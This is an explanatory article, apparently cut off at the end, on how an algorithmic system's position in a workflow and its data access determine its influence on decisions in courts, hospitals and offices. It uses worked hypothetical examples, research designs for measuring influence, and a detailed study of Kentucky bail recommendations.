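# How deployment position and data access determine an AI system's influence in institutions

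## What capability, position, data access and influence mean

Courts, hospitals, banks and government departments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort incoming cases, estimate risks, summarize files and suggest decisions. An official or a professional usually still signs the result. How much the system changes what the institution does therefore depends on how good the system is, at what stage of the work its output arrives, who sees that output, and which records the system can read. The same system can change many decisions in one office and hardly any in another.

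Capability is how well a model performs a task when someone tests it alone with stated inputs. Deployment position, or position, is where the system's output enters a workflow, who sees it, and what happens if nobody objects. Data access means the records and other inputs the system can read when it produces its output. Influence is the share of decisions, or the amount of an outcome such as money spent or days in detention, that would have been different without the system.

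Influence is harder to observe than capability, position or data access. Measuring it means comparing the decision an official makes with the system to the one she would have made without it, and only one of these can be observed in any given case. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models this comparison using the decision a person makes without a recommendation and whether she complies when given one. Influence over a batch of cases is the fraction in which the decision with the system differs from the decision without it. Estimating that fraction requires a research design, such as a randomised trial, that uses comparable cases to fill in the unobserved decisions.

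### What the systems are and what they can read

A risk score is a number that estimates the chance of some event, such as a missed court date. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use for people awaiting trial, is simple enough to work out by hand. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes it as a sum of whole-number weights for nine risk factors. Its designers derived the weights from a regression, a statistical fit of past misconduct to the characteristics of each case, on 750,000 observations. COMPAS, another pretrial tool, uses hundreds of inputs and a machine-learning model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. With either tool, the judge receives a number or a band such as "moderate".

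A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. This lets it answer questions, draft letters and summarize long files. In an office, the model is one part of a larger system. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, counts the standing instructions that an operator places before each request, and any database from which the system retrieves documents, as part of the system. These additions can change what the system can do. In one of the paper's examples, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may show some once its instructions include the manual for attack software.

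Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, also separate a system's capabilities from its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that its surroundings give it. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under any possible set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining more affordances from its current situation. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find a calculator. Sharkey and colleagues wrote with catastrophic risks in mind, but the distinction also works well for ordinary casework. Position and data access are both affordances in this sense, and an office can widen or narrow either one without changing the model. They are still worth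 treating separately because an office may grant one without the other, as when a system can read every file in the archive but sends its findings to a folder that nobody opens.

Outsiders often cannot tell what data a deployed system reads. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 21.4% of the systems used personal information and that 24.4% of the entries did not specify their data. By contrast, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods drew on 28 separate banks of personal data. Even a full list of inputs would only set an upper limit on what can affect the output. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) warns that a model may be able to recite a record without using it in its judgment.

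### Where the output enters the work

A system in the filter position determines which cases a person will look at. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which an AI assessment ranks the applicants and only those above a cut-off go on to a selection meeting and an interview. The system's assessment alone eliminates everyone below the cut-off. The interviewers exercise real judgment, but only about the applicants who remain.

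An AI system acting as an adviser gives its output to the person before she decides, and she is free to ignore it. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) calls this influence "soft" and uses a game theory model to work out its limits. In the model, as the aims of the algorithm and the judge diverge, the information that can usefully pass between them becomes coarser and the algorithm has less influence over the decision. A system can also act as a check after the person has committed to a decision. It compares her decision with its own output and alerts her if the two conflict. Designers often limit these alerts to one kind of conflict, such as cases that the person has dismissed and the system has not.

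The summariser changes what the decision-maker knows about the case without recommending a decision. Das and colleagues found that a large share of the Canadian systems do informational work of this kind (retrieval, summaries, transcripts), and they argue that it shifts an official's discretion from interpreting material to verifying the system's interpretation. Their evidence is the wording of the register rather than the behaviour of officials, so this effect on influence is a plausible hypothesis. Informational work is also hard to separate from advice. One Canadian system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers, and Das and colleagues class it with the systems that direct action.

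A sole decider's output takes effect without anyone's approval. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The finance workers worked with automated underwriting, which approved or refused loans and left them to tell the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," a banker said.

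A system's position also includes what happens if nobody objects. A default is the action an institution takes unless someone changes it, and a recommendation can become one without any formal rule. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." But a default does not guarantee influence. Staff at a restaurant or retail chain can stop following it. One crew member in the same study described colleagues who followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection and then went back to working as they pleased. Some capable systems never get a position at all. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) reports on two screening projects in public systems where the main question was whether the institution could collect the right data and send the outputs to qualified people. One of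 them, based on body measurements, had too few places to refer people to.

Positions differ in when the output arrives, who sees it, and how far it goes toward making the decision. Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, describes four settings that differ in this last respect. In the first, the decision-maker has no algorithmic information. In the second, they get a prediction, which estimates a fact or risk without advising what to do. In the third, they also get a recommendation, which explicitly states which action to take. In the fourth, a rule turns the prediction into the decision, and the person has no say.

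A recommendation contains a value judgment that a prediction lacks, though researchers often call both "the algorithm". Two counties could use the same estimate of a defendant's chance of missing a court date, and one could recommend release while the other recommends money bail. A recommendation may also influence a decision-maker without giving her new information. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty when she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. She therefore follows the recommendation more often, and her decisions get worse because they use less of what she privately knows about the case.

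### One model in four positions

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's position can matter. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases, of which 100 merit action, such as an inspection, and 900 do not. A model correctly flags 80 of the 100 and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900. A reviewer working without the model would act on 70 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group, so the reviewer is as likely to err on cases the model got wrong as on cases it got right.

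The model can change a decision only where it and the reviewer disagree. Among the 100 cases that merit action, the model flags 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 that the reviewer declines, and the reviewer acts on 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 that the model does not flag. Among the other 900, the model flags 0.1 × 0.95 × 900 = 85.5 that the reviewer declines, and the reviewer acts on 0.9 × 0.05 × 900 = 40.5 that the model does not flag. On average, then, only the model would pick out 109.5 cases and only the reviewer would pick out 54.5, for a total of 164 disagreements.

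If the office makes the model the sole decider, every disagreement goes the model's way and 164 decisions change. If the model is a filter and nobody sees the unflagged cases, 54.5 decisions change, because the reviewer would have acted on those cases but never sees them. She still declines the 109.5 flagged cases that she would have declined without the model. If the model instead advises her on every case before she decides, and she yields in 20% of disagreements, 0.2 × 164 = 32.8 decisions change. If the model is a later check that issues an alert only when she has declined a flagged case, it can affect only the 109.5 cases, and at the same 20% it changes 21.9 decisions.

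| Arrangement | Decisions changed | Cases acted on that merit it | Cases acted on that do not | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | none | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| Model as sole decider | 164 | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| Model as filter | 54.5 | 56 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Model as adviser | 32.8 | 72 | 54 | 82 |
| Model as later check | 21.9 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 87.3 |

The model sorts 89% of the cases correctly in every row, compared with 92.5% for the reviewer, but its influence varies more than sevenfold.

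The order of the rows is less certain than the spread between them. If the reviewer yielded in a third of disagreements, the adviser would have slightly more influence than the filter. The assumption that the model and the reviewer judge cases independently matters even more. If the model flagged every case on which she would act, only 55 disagreements would remain (10 among the cases that merit action, 45 among the rest), all of them flagged cases that she would decline. The sole decider would then change 55 decisions, the adviser and the later check would change 11 each, and the filter would change none, because it would withhold no case on which she would act. A filter's influence comes from the cases on which the reviewer's judgment differs from the model's, and testing the model alone gives no information about those cases.

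Data access can be varied in the same way. Suppose the office fails to connect one set of records, so the model flags only 50 of the 100 cases that merit action and still flags 90 of the others. Its capability, measured with the full records, is unchanged. As a later check, it now changes 20.1 decisions instead of 21.9. As a filter, it changes 75.5 instead of 54.5, because the reviewer never sees more of the cases on which she would have acted. Poorer information has made the model more influential as a filter, and the reviewer now catches only 35 of the 70 meriting cases she would have caught alone.

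### How influence differs from accuracy, adherence and authority

Influence does not measure benefit. In the example, the filter is the only arrangement that lowers the total number of errors, but it also raises the number of missed cases from 30 to 44. It avoids 40.5 needless actions and adds 14 misses, so it is worth having only if the office regards a miss as less than about 2.9 times as bad as a needless action. A tax office might accept that, but a child protection agency probably would not.

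Influence does not follow from adherence either. Adherence is how often people act as the system advised, whether or not the advice was the reason. The reviewer and the model agree on 836 of the 1,000 cases before she sees any of its output. With the model as her adviser, her decisions match its output in 868.8 cases, so adherence is about 87%, but the model's influence is 3.3%. If a vendor reports that staff follow the system nine times out of ten, that may be mostly because the cases are easy.

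Totals can also understate a system's influence. With the adviser in place, the office acts on 126 cases instead of 115, a net change of 11, but 32.8 individual decisions are different. The other changes cancel out because the advice leads the reviewer to act in some cases and not to act in others. A study that compares only overall rates, such as release or referral rates, can therefore undercount the people a system has affected.

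Formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision, is another separate concept. The reviewer has it in every row of the table except that of the sole decider. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems which structure people's choices are in effect decision-makers, even where humans formally keep the final say. That is a fair description of the filter, since 830 of the 1,000 cases end without human review. It exaggerates the role of the later check, where the reviewer overrules four alerts in five. Judging the claim therefore requires a separate figure for each position.

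### Older accounts of power in organisations

Even before AI, the person who signed a decision did not always control it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they call real authority, and explain the difference by who knows what. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects would pay off. The superior succeeds with probability E and then picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate succeeds with probability e. If only he succeeds, she approves his proposal because it is better for her on average than a blind choice or no project. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

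A subordinate who is informed 80% of the time has real authority in 8% of cases if his superior is informed 90% of the time. If she has so much work that she is informed only 30% of the time, his share rises to 56%, with no change in his competence or her rights. Urgency has the same effect as overload. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually have to accept it.

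Part of this theory applies to AI systems only with caution. The subordinate in the model has private interests and works harder when his superior interferes less, and neither is obviously true of a risk score. The part about information applies directly. A reviewer with a few minutes for each file is an uninformed superior for most of her cases, so she has good reason to approve what the system proposes.

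In 1962 Mechanic, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, asked why secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates hold power that their rank does not explain. He traced it to their access to and control over persons, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the organisation's equipment and resources. Holding a central position and being hard to replace also counted. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) followed one gatekeeper who filtered information during a decision about an innovation, and argued that such uncertain decisions leave more room for filtering. In these accounts, data access and position reinforce each other. A secretary has power because she sees the correspondence and sits between it and the director, and she would lose much of that power if either changed.

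This kind of influence is easy to miss if one studies only openly contested decisions. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, criticized the political scientist Robert Dahl for studying power in New Haven, Connecticut, by counting who successfully initiated or vetoed policies. They argued that power has a second face, which is sustaining the values and procedures that keep certain issues from coming up at all. Dahl had treated a citizens' commission as nearly powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would fit equally well with a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. An override log, the record of human decisions that depart from a system's recommendations, is ambiguous in the same way. One would expect an empty log if nobody needed the system, but also if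 nobody dared or had time to contradict it.

Critics have doubted that anyone can study what never comes up for decision. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish covert control from the general bias of an institution's procedures, and that their approach did not help empirical work. The objection about empirical work applies less to an AI filter than to a city's elite, because the filter can keep a list of everything it rejected. An office that wants to know the filter's influence can send a random sample from that list to a reviewer. A summariser is harder to examine, because someone has to read the whole file to find the facts it left out.

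## How researchers separate the effect of position from that of capability

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) write D(1) for the decision with an AI recommendation and D(0) for the decision without one. To compare influence, we can extend this notation so that D(m, p, a) is the decision an office reaches in a case with model m, position p and data access a, and D(0) is the decision with no system.

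To separate the effect of position from that of capability, researchers change either the model or its position and keep everything else the same, including data access. They measure the effect of position by comparing the decisions that result when the same model is placed in two different positions. They measure the effect of capability by comparing the decisions that result when two models are placed in the same position, provided the models differ only in how well they do the task. A system's influence is the share of cases in which the decision differs from the one made without the system.

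Only one of these decisions is made in any case, so every research design must use a substitute for the others and relies on an assumption that can be false.

### Assigning access at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turned the Public Safety Assessment's scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. The county produced a recommendation for every case in the trial, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where it was hidden and 75.5% of the 948 where it was shown, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Because the selection was random, the cases with hidden recommendations show what the judge would probably have done in the other cases without the tool.

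Showing the judge the tool's recommendation barely changed the overall rate of cash bail, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because two opposite shifts almost cancelled out. The rate rose from 43% to 52% where the tool recommended cash bail and fell from 15% to 11% where it recommended release. The 5.6-point net shift toward the tool's advice is a minimum estimate of its influence, because any decisions that moved away from the advice would offset some that moved toward it.

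This trial compares D(m, p, a) with D(0), so it measures the influence of one complete arrangement. Dividing that influence between model and position requires more groups. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that held the model and its data fixed. In it, 228 US critical care physicians were asked how they would treat invented patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Physicians who received a single recommended treatment chose one that an expert panel had rated optimal in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those given a few options to consider and 42.9% for those given a few options to avoid. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions.

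The only statistically clear difference was between giving physicians the recommended treatment and giving them the options to avoid, and no form of advice was clearly better than none. The model's capability cannot explain that difference, because the same model was used throughout. But the three forms of advice also showed physicians different parts of the model's ranking, so the experiment varied the information they received as well as how firmly the system advised them.

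Randomising case by case assumes that seeing the output in one case does not change how a person decides the next. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. In one of their models, seeing a recommendation makes people more likely to agree with it, and this effect grows with past exposure. Suppose the immediate effect is 4 points and constant exposure adds another 6, so full deployment would raise agreement by 10 points. A trial that shows the output in half of all cases gives people only half that exposure, so its long-run estimate would be 4 + 3 = 7 points. If people instead grew tired of alerts, the same trial would overstate the effect.

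Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising decision-makers rather than cases. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the others start or stop using it on staggered dates. Comparing people who have just started with people who have never had it measures the tool's immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new starters measures the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has changed their own skill. This design needs many more decision-makers, which a single courthouse or clinic may not have.

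People with access to a tool may never open it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned access with everyone assigned none, regardless of use. It assumes that the groups stay comparable, with few people dropping out and nobody in the second group borrowing the tool. If half the staff assigned access open the tool and it changes 8% of their decisions, the intention-to-treat effect is 4%. Dividing that 4% by the share who opened the tool gives the 8% effect among users, as long as assignment affects only those who use it.

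For a study of position, the intention-to-treat effect, here 4%, is usually more useful than the effect among users alone. Whether people open a tool depends partly on where the office has put it, and an analysis of users alone leaves out that part of the effect. A small intention-to-treat effect is often misread as evidence of a poor model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that randomised caseworkers' access to a tool for matching jobseekers with employment programmes. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so the trial provided little evidence about the quality of its suggestions.

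### Using a change of rules or a score cut-off

Without a randomised trial, researchers look for a change that affected some offices and not others. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change over time in the unaffected offices from the change in the affected ones. If offices that adopt a tool go from acting on 20% of cases to 26%, while other offices go from 20% to 23%, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The main assumption is that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool.

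Before-and-after comparisons typically fail when another reform is introduced at the same time as the AI system. Liu and colleagues note that when jail populations fall after the introduction of risk scores, it is hard to separate the effect of the scores from that of a wider movement for prosecutorial reform. These comparisons are most informative about position when the model and data are already in place and a new rule changes only what officials must do with the output. Albright's research on Kentucky, which compares bail decisions before and after a 2011 law, is of this kind.

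Researchers can make a narrower comparison using a score cut-off. Suppose an agency sends every case that scores 70 or more to a supervisor. Cases that score 69 and 70 are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes between them probably comes from the supervisor's review. Because the same model scored both cases from the same kinds of records, the jump is an effect of position.

This comparison works only if nothing else changes at a score of 70 and staff cannot move cases across that cut-off. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that child welfare caseworkers have manipulated a risk tool's inputs to get the result they wanted. If caseworkers do this near the cut-off, the cases on either side are no longer alike. Even when both conditions hold, the result applies only to cases near the cut-off and is little guide to how much a supervisor would change in a case that scores 20 or 95.

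### Changing the model or its inputs

In shadow mode, an office runs a system on live cases and records the output without showing it to anyone. The Dane County trial did this in the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, and the judge's decision differed from the hidden recommendation in 30.1% of them. If the county had made the tool the sole decider, about 30% of decisions would have changed. As an adviser, the same tool produced a net shift of 5.6 percentage points. Both figures involve the same model, inputs and court, so the gap between them comes from position. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone tended to make worse decisions than the judge, so giving it more influence would not have been an improvement here.

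Results from shadow mode apply to live use only if the live system would read the same records and staff would keep filling them in the same way once they knew a model was reading them. The typical problem is that staff can't react to output they don't see, so if the system is meant to advise them, counting its disagreements with their decisions shows only where it could have influence.

To test the effect of data access, an analyst can run the model again on the same case with one record removed or altered, and compare the outputs. This assumes that the rest of the file does not contain the same information, but it often does. *Transparency as Answerability* describes a recruitment tool whose developers kept CVs out of the scoring, so altering a CV cannot change a candidate's score. However, the tool scores answers typed in a chat interview, and the language of those answers could still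 reveal something about the candidate's background. To find out whether a changed output also changes the decision, the analyst has to show the two outputs to comparable decision-makers.

Researchers can test the effect of capability by changing only the model. One group works with the old model and another with the new one, while the interface, timing and records stay the same. This isolates capability only if users respond solely to the difference in output. Real upgrades tend not to meet that condition, because a new model often comes with a new interface and a better reputation, and staff may still treat it with the trust or suspicion they learned from the old one.

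A replacement study must also use the kind of cases the office finds hard, because a model that outperforms people on average can do worse than they do on the cases where they are most likely to want its advice. When Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treatments the original clinicians chose, but this advantage disappeared for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely. In the experiment's difficult cases, always following the recommended treatment would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

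### Tracing who can exclude a case

An office can learn something about position before a system makes or changes any decision by drawing the workflow as a network of steps and tracing each possible rejection back to its origins. *Transparency as Answerability* does this for a municipality that was considering the recruitment tool. In the existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager score the applications separately, then agree on a shortlist at a selection meeting. After tests, interviews and reference checks, the hiring manager makes the final choice.

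The paper places the same tool in this process in three ways. Under minimal integration, the tool takes in applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement, and staff assess everyone else in full. Under assessment integration, the tool's ranking replaces the two separate human scores, but the selection meeting still considers every candidate on the list. Under full integration, there is no meeting, and only candidates the tool places above a cut-off go on to tests and interviews.

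The levels of integration differ in which steps lead to a candidate's rejection at the ranking stage. With minimal integration, no one is rejected at this stage. With assessment integration, the selection meeting is one of the steps, so staff can rescue a candidate with a low rank. According to the paper, they are less likely to do so than before, because they haven't scored anyone themselves and overriding the ranking means working through a detailed score sheet. With full integration, every step is part of the vendor's system.

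Two details complicate the paper's conclusion that no human assessor sees the people below the cut-off. The vendor sends a minority of candidates' answers to outsourced human scorers, so a person had assessed some of the rejected candidates, though the vendor's interface did not disclose this at the time. The filter for mandatory requirements also removes people automatically under all three arrangements. The contrast between the arrangements therefore applies to the ranking stage, where most of the judgment is made, but not to every rejection.

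Path tracing assumes that the diagram matches what people do, so it fails when there is an unrecorded route, such as a hiring manager who lets friends through. It also does not produce a count. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, and the analysis does not estimate how many good candidates the municipality would lose with full integration. One author co-owns the auditing firm that did the underlying assessment, but readers can check the structural argument against the published diagrams.

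### Two models in two positions

To separate the effect of position from that of capability, a study has to vary both. In a hypothetical example, an office tries a weak and a strong model, each first as a tool that staff consult on request and then as one whose output appears automatically for every case, while keeping data access the same.

| Share of decisions changed | On request | Automatic |
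|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 8% |
| Strong model | 3% | 14% |

Going from the weak model on request to the strong model appearing automatically raises influence by 12 points, from 2% to 14%. This increase can be correctly divided between capability and position in two ways, depending on which the office changes first. If it changes the model first, influence rises from 2% to 3%, so capability accounts for 1 point and position for the other 11. If it changes the position first, influence rises from 2% to 8%, and then to 14% with the better model, so capability and position account for 6 points each.

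The estimated effect of each change depends on which is made first, because the two changes interact. Alone, the better model adds 1 point and the automatic display adds 6, but together they add 12. The extra 5 points appear only when both changes are present, so adding the changes one at a time attributes those points to whichever comes second.

One convention is to average each input's contribution over the possible orders. This gives capability (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 points and position (11 + 6) / 2 = 8.5. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend this method to economists in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. It is the only method that meets four conditions, including that the parts add up to the total and that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. With two inputs, it gives each half of the interaction, here 2.5 points.

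That is a fair way to divide the 5 points, but it does not show how many of them each factor caused. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and he concluded that the proper object of study was the full table of results for each combination of the two.

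How much influence a better model adds depends on the tool's position in the office. If the tool's output already appears automatically, a better model adds 6 points of influence. If staff have to ask for the output, it adds 1. The average of 3.5 is wrong for both offices. The comparison between position and capability also depends on the scale. In ratios, the better model multiplies influence by 1.5 on request and by 1.75 when automatic, while moving from on request to automatic multiplies it by 4 with the weaker model and by about 4.7 with the better one. The effect of position then looks clearly larger, whichever change comes first, although in points the two effects can be equal.

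### Agreement rates, benchmark scores and comparisons between institutions

Offices rarely have data for all four cells of such a table, but they often have a log of how often staff agreed with the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, calls this rate the agreement fraction, another term for adherence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first decision already matched the advice.

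Ranking systems by how often people agree with them can put the less influential system first. The Dane County judge agreed with the visible recommendation 75.5% of the time, but showing it had raised agreement by only 5.6 points. Physicians who received a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for the same treatments without advice. The advice therefore added 18.8 points, more than three times the effect measured in Dane County.

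A better measure is the switch fraction, the share of decisions people change after seeing the advice. It requires people to answer before they see the advice, so the system acts as a second opinion. The result may not carry over to an office where the output is on the screen from the start. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) avoids this problem by using a control group. For each case, it divides the shift toward the advice by the share of unadvised people who disagreed with it. A rough application to the Dane County totals gives 5.6 / 30.1, or about 19% of disagreements. The method sets the rate to zero when people move away from the advice, which is sensible for measuring acceptance but omits influence in the opposite direction.

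Advice can also lead people to a third option. When the recommended treatment was poor, the physicians chose a neighbouring plan, such as a slightly different dose of fluid, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice. That increase was not statistically clear by itself, but the physicians chose neighbouring plans much more often under poor advice than under good advice, and those plans were optimal far more often than more distant ones. A log of whether physicians agreed with the system would record all these decisions as rejections.

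A more basic limitation of benchmark scores is that they compare a model's output with a known answer and don't account for any decisions an office makes. The strong model in the invented table would therefore have the same score in both columns. Liu and colleagues observe that a perfect predictor changes nothing if decision-makers ignore it, while a weak one could improve results by prompting closer oversight. A high score may make staff more willing to follow a system, but researchers can only find out how much more by studying staff decisions.

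Comparing an institution that uses a tool as a filter with one that uses it as an adviser usually doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the model's capability and data access also differ, along with the caseload, the staff and the law. The problem remains even if both institutions buy the same product, since each connects its own records and sets its own thresholds.

The starting point D(0) may also differ. Liu and colleagues discuss research on housing assistance in which the alternative to a predictive model was a set of priority categories, such as local ties or health needs. Suppose one housing office already ranks applicants by health needs and another lets its caseworkers decide the order. A model that gives most weight to health would change few decisions in the first office and perhaps many in the second, even if it had the same position and data in both.

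## Kentucky bail decisions: the same risk scores with and without a recommendation

Bail judges in Kentucky already had a risk score for each defendant when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation to most of the scores. The law changed which action a judge had to give a reason for refusing, but the tool and the records behind it stayed the same.

A bail decision sets the conditions on which someone leaves jail before trial. The judge may require money, and Kentucky has no commercial bail bond industry, so a defendant who cannot raise the money stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Albright calls a decision "lenient" if it requires no money.

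### A fixed score and a new default

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment was a list of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A court employee called a pretrial officer added up the points and classed the defendant as low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24). For example, a defendant with another case pending (7 points), a previous misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) and no verified local address (2) scored 13, which meant moderate risk. A previous felony conviction would have added one point and made the same defendant high risk.

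Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores and made no recommendation for the rest. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk." The law also required the call to include the risk level, which complicates the analysis.

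The cut-off reflected the legislature's goal of a smaller jail population. About 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting lenient bail in under a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 instead of below 14.

The law did not change how officers calculated risk. But Kentucky had changed some of the risk tool's weights on March 18, 2011, and it replaced the tool with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. Albright therefore uses only the roughly 131,000 decisions made between those dates. She also leaves out offences for which the new law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of defendants reaching a judge would otherwise have changed in the same month as the recommendation.

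### Two theories of what a recommendation does

Albright models a judge who cares about her reputation. If she requires money, the defendant may stay in jail, which has some cost to her. If she does not, the defendant may miss court or commit a crime, and her decision then looks like a mistake. She requires money when

Pr(misconduct) / Pr(detention) > cost of detention / cost of a visible mistake,

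where Pr(misconduct) is the chance of misconduct after a lenient decision and Pr(detention) is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail.

Suppose money bail would keep half of such defendants in jail, and the judge considers a visible mistake five times as bad as a detention. She then requires money bail whenever the chance of misconduct exceeds 0.5 × 1/5, or 10%. If a recommendation of leniency makes her consider a mistake only three times as bad, her threshold rises to 0.5 × 1/3, or about 17%. Defendants whose risk falls between the two thresholds now get lenient bail, although their estimated risk has not changed.

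Kentucky judges already knew the risk level, so if a recommendation matters only because it informs them about risk, the new law should have changed nothing. If instead judges who follow a recommendation face milder consequences for a mistake, lenient decisions should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed as common as before for high-risk defendants.

### What happened after June 2011

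The results fit the second theory. Albright uses a difference-in-differences analysis with high-risk defendants as the comparison group, and finds that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. That is an increase of about 50% over their rate of 31% before the law. Lenient bail rose at every score from 0 to 13, by 14.8 points on a base of 60% at a score of 0 and by 10.1 points on a base of 18% at a score of 13.

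Because the weights changed in March, Albright has less than three months of data from before the law, a short period for checking that the two groups were moving in parallel. But the rates for low and moderate scores jumped as soon as the law took effect, and a slow divergence between the groups would not produce a jump.

A second analysis looks at defendants near the cut-off. After the law, a defendant just below a score of 14 was 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than one just above it. The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because at the same score the label also switches from moderate to high and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rises from around 40% to 60%. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one (a difference-in-discontinuities estimate) leaves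 6.2 points. Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

### How often judges had already used the score

Both estimates could be too high, because some judges may never have asked for the risk level before June 2011. The law would have given those judges a prediction and a recommendation at the same time.

To estimate how often judges used the risk level before the law, Albright looks at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the judges who had not been using the level reacted to it the same way as those who had, judges used it in about 80% (7.9 / 9.9) of cases before the law.

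The 6.2 points at the upper cut-off are therefore the effect of the recommendation, R, plus a fifth of the effect of the label, L, so R = 6.2 − 0.2L. Before the law, judges were using the label in 80% of cases and the gap was 6.5 points, so 0.8L cannot exceed 6.5 and L cannot exceed 8.1. R must then lie between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Relative to the base of 16%, the recommendation made lenient decisions roughly 30% to 40% more common.

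The 50% and 30–40% figures, which Albright's introduction sets side by side, describe different defendants. The 50% covers everyone with a low or moderate score, while the 30–40% applies to people near the cut-off, for whom the uncorrected figure was already about 40%. The 30–40% is therefore not the original 50% with the confounder removed. Albright cannot make the same correction for the whole group, because her data do not show how hearing any risk level at all changes a judge's decision.

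The lower end of the range also depends heavily on the 80% figure, which Albright derives from a two-point difference that is not statistically significant. If judges had used the level in only 60% of earlier cases, the minimum effect would be 1.9 points instead of 4.6. At 50%, the minimum would vanish. These minimums assume that the jump in felony convictions had no effect on bail, which is unlikely, so the true effect is probably some way above them.

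Albright also runs a test whose result does not depend on how many judges had been using the score. It covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of 0, about 7% of cases. They had no pending cases, no convictions and no missed court dates, so judges hardly needed a label to see that they were low risk. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. The test uses the same comparison group and short period before the law as the main analysis, but it is the study's best evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

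### Whether the recommendation protects judges from blame

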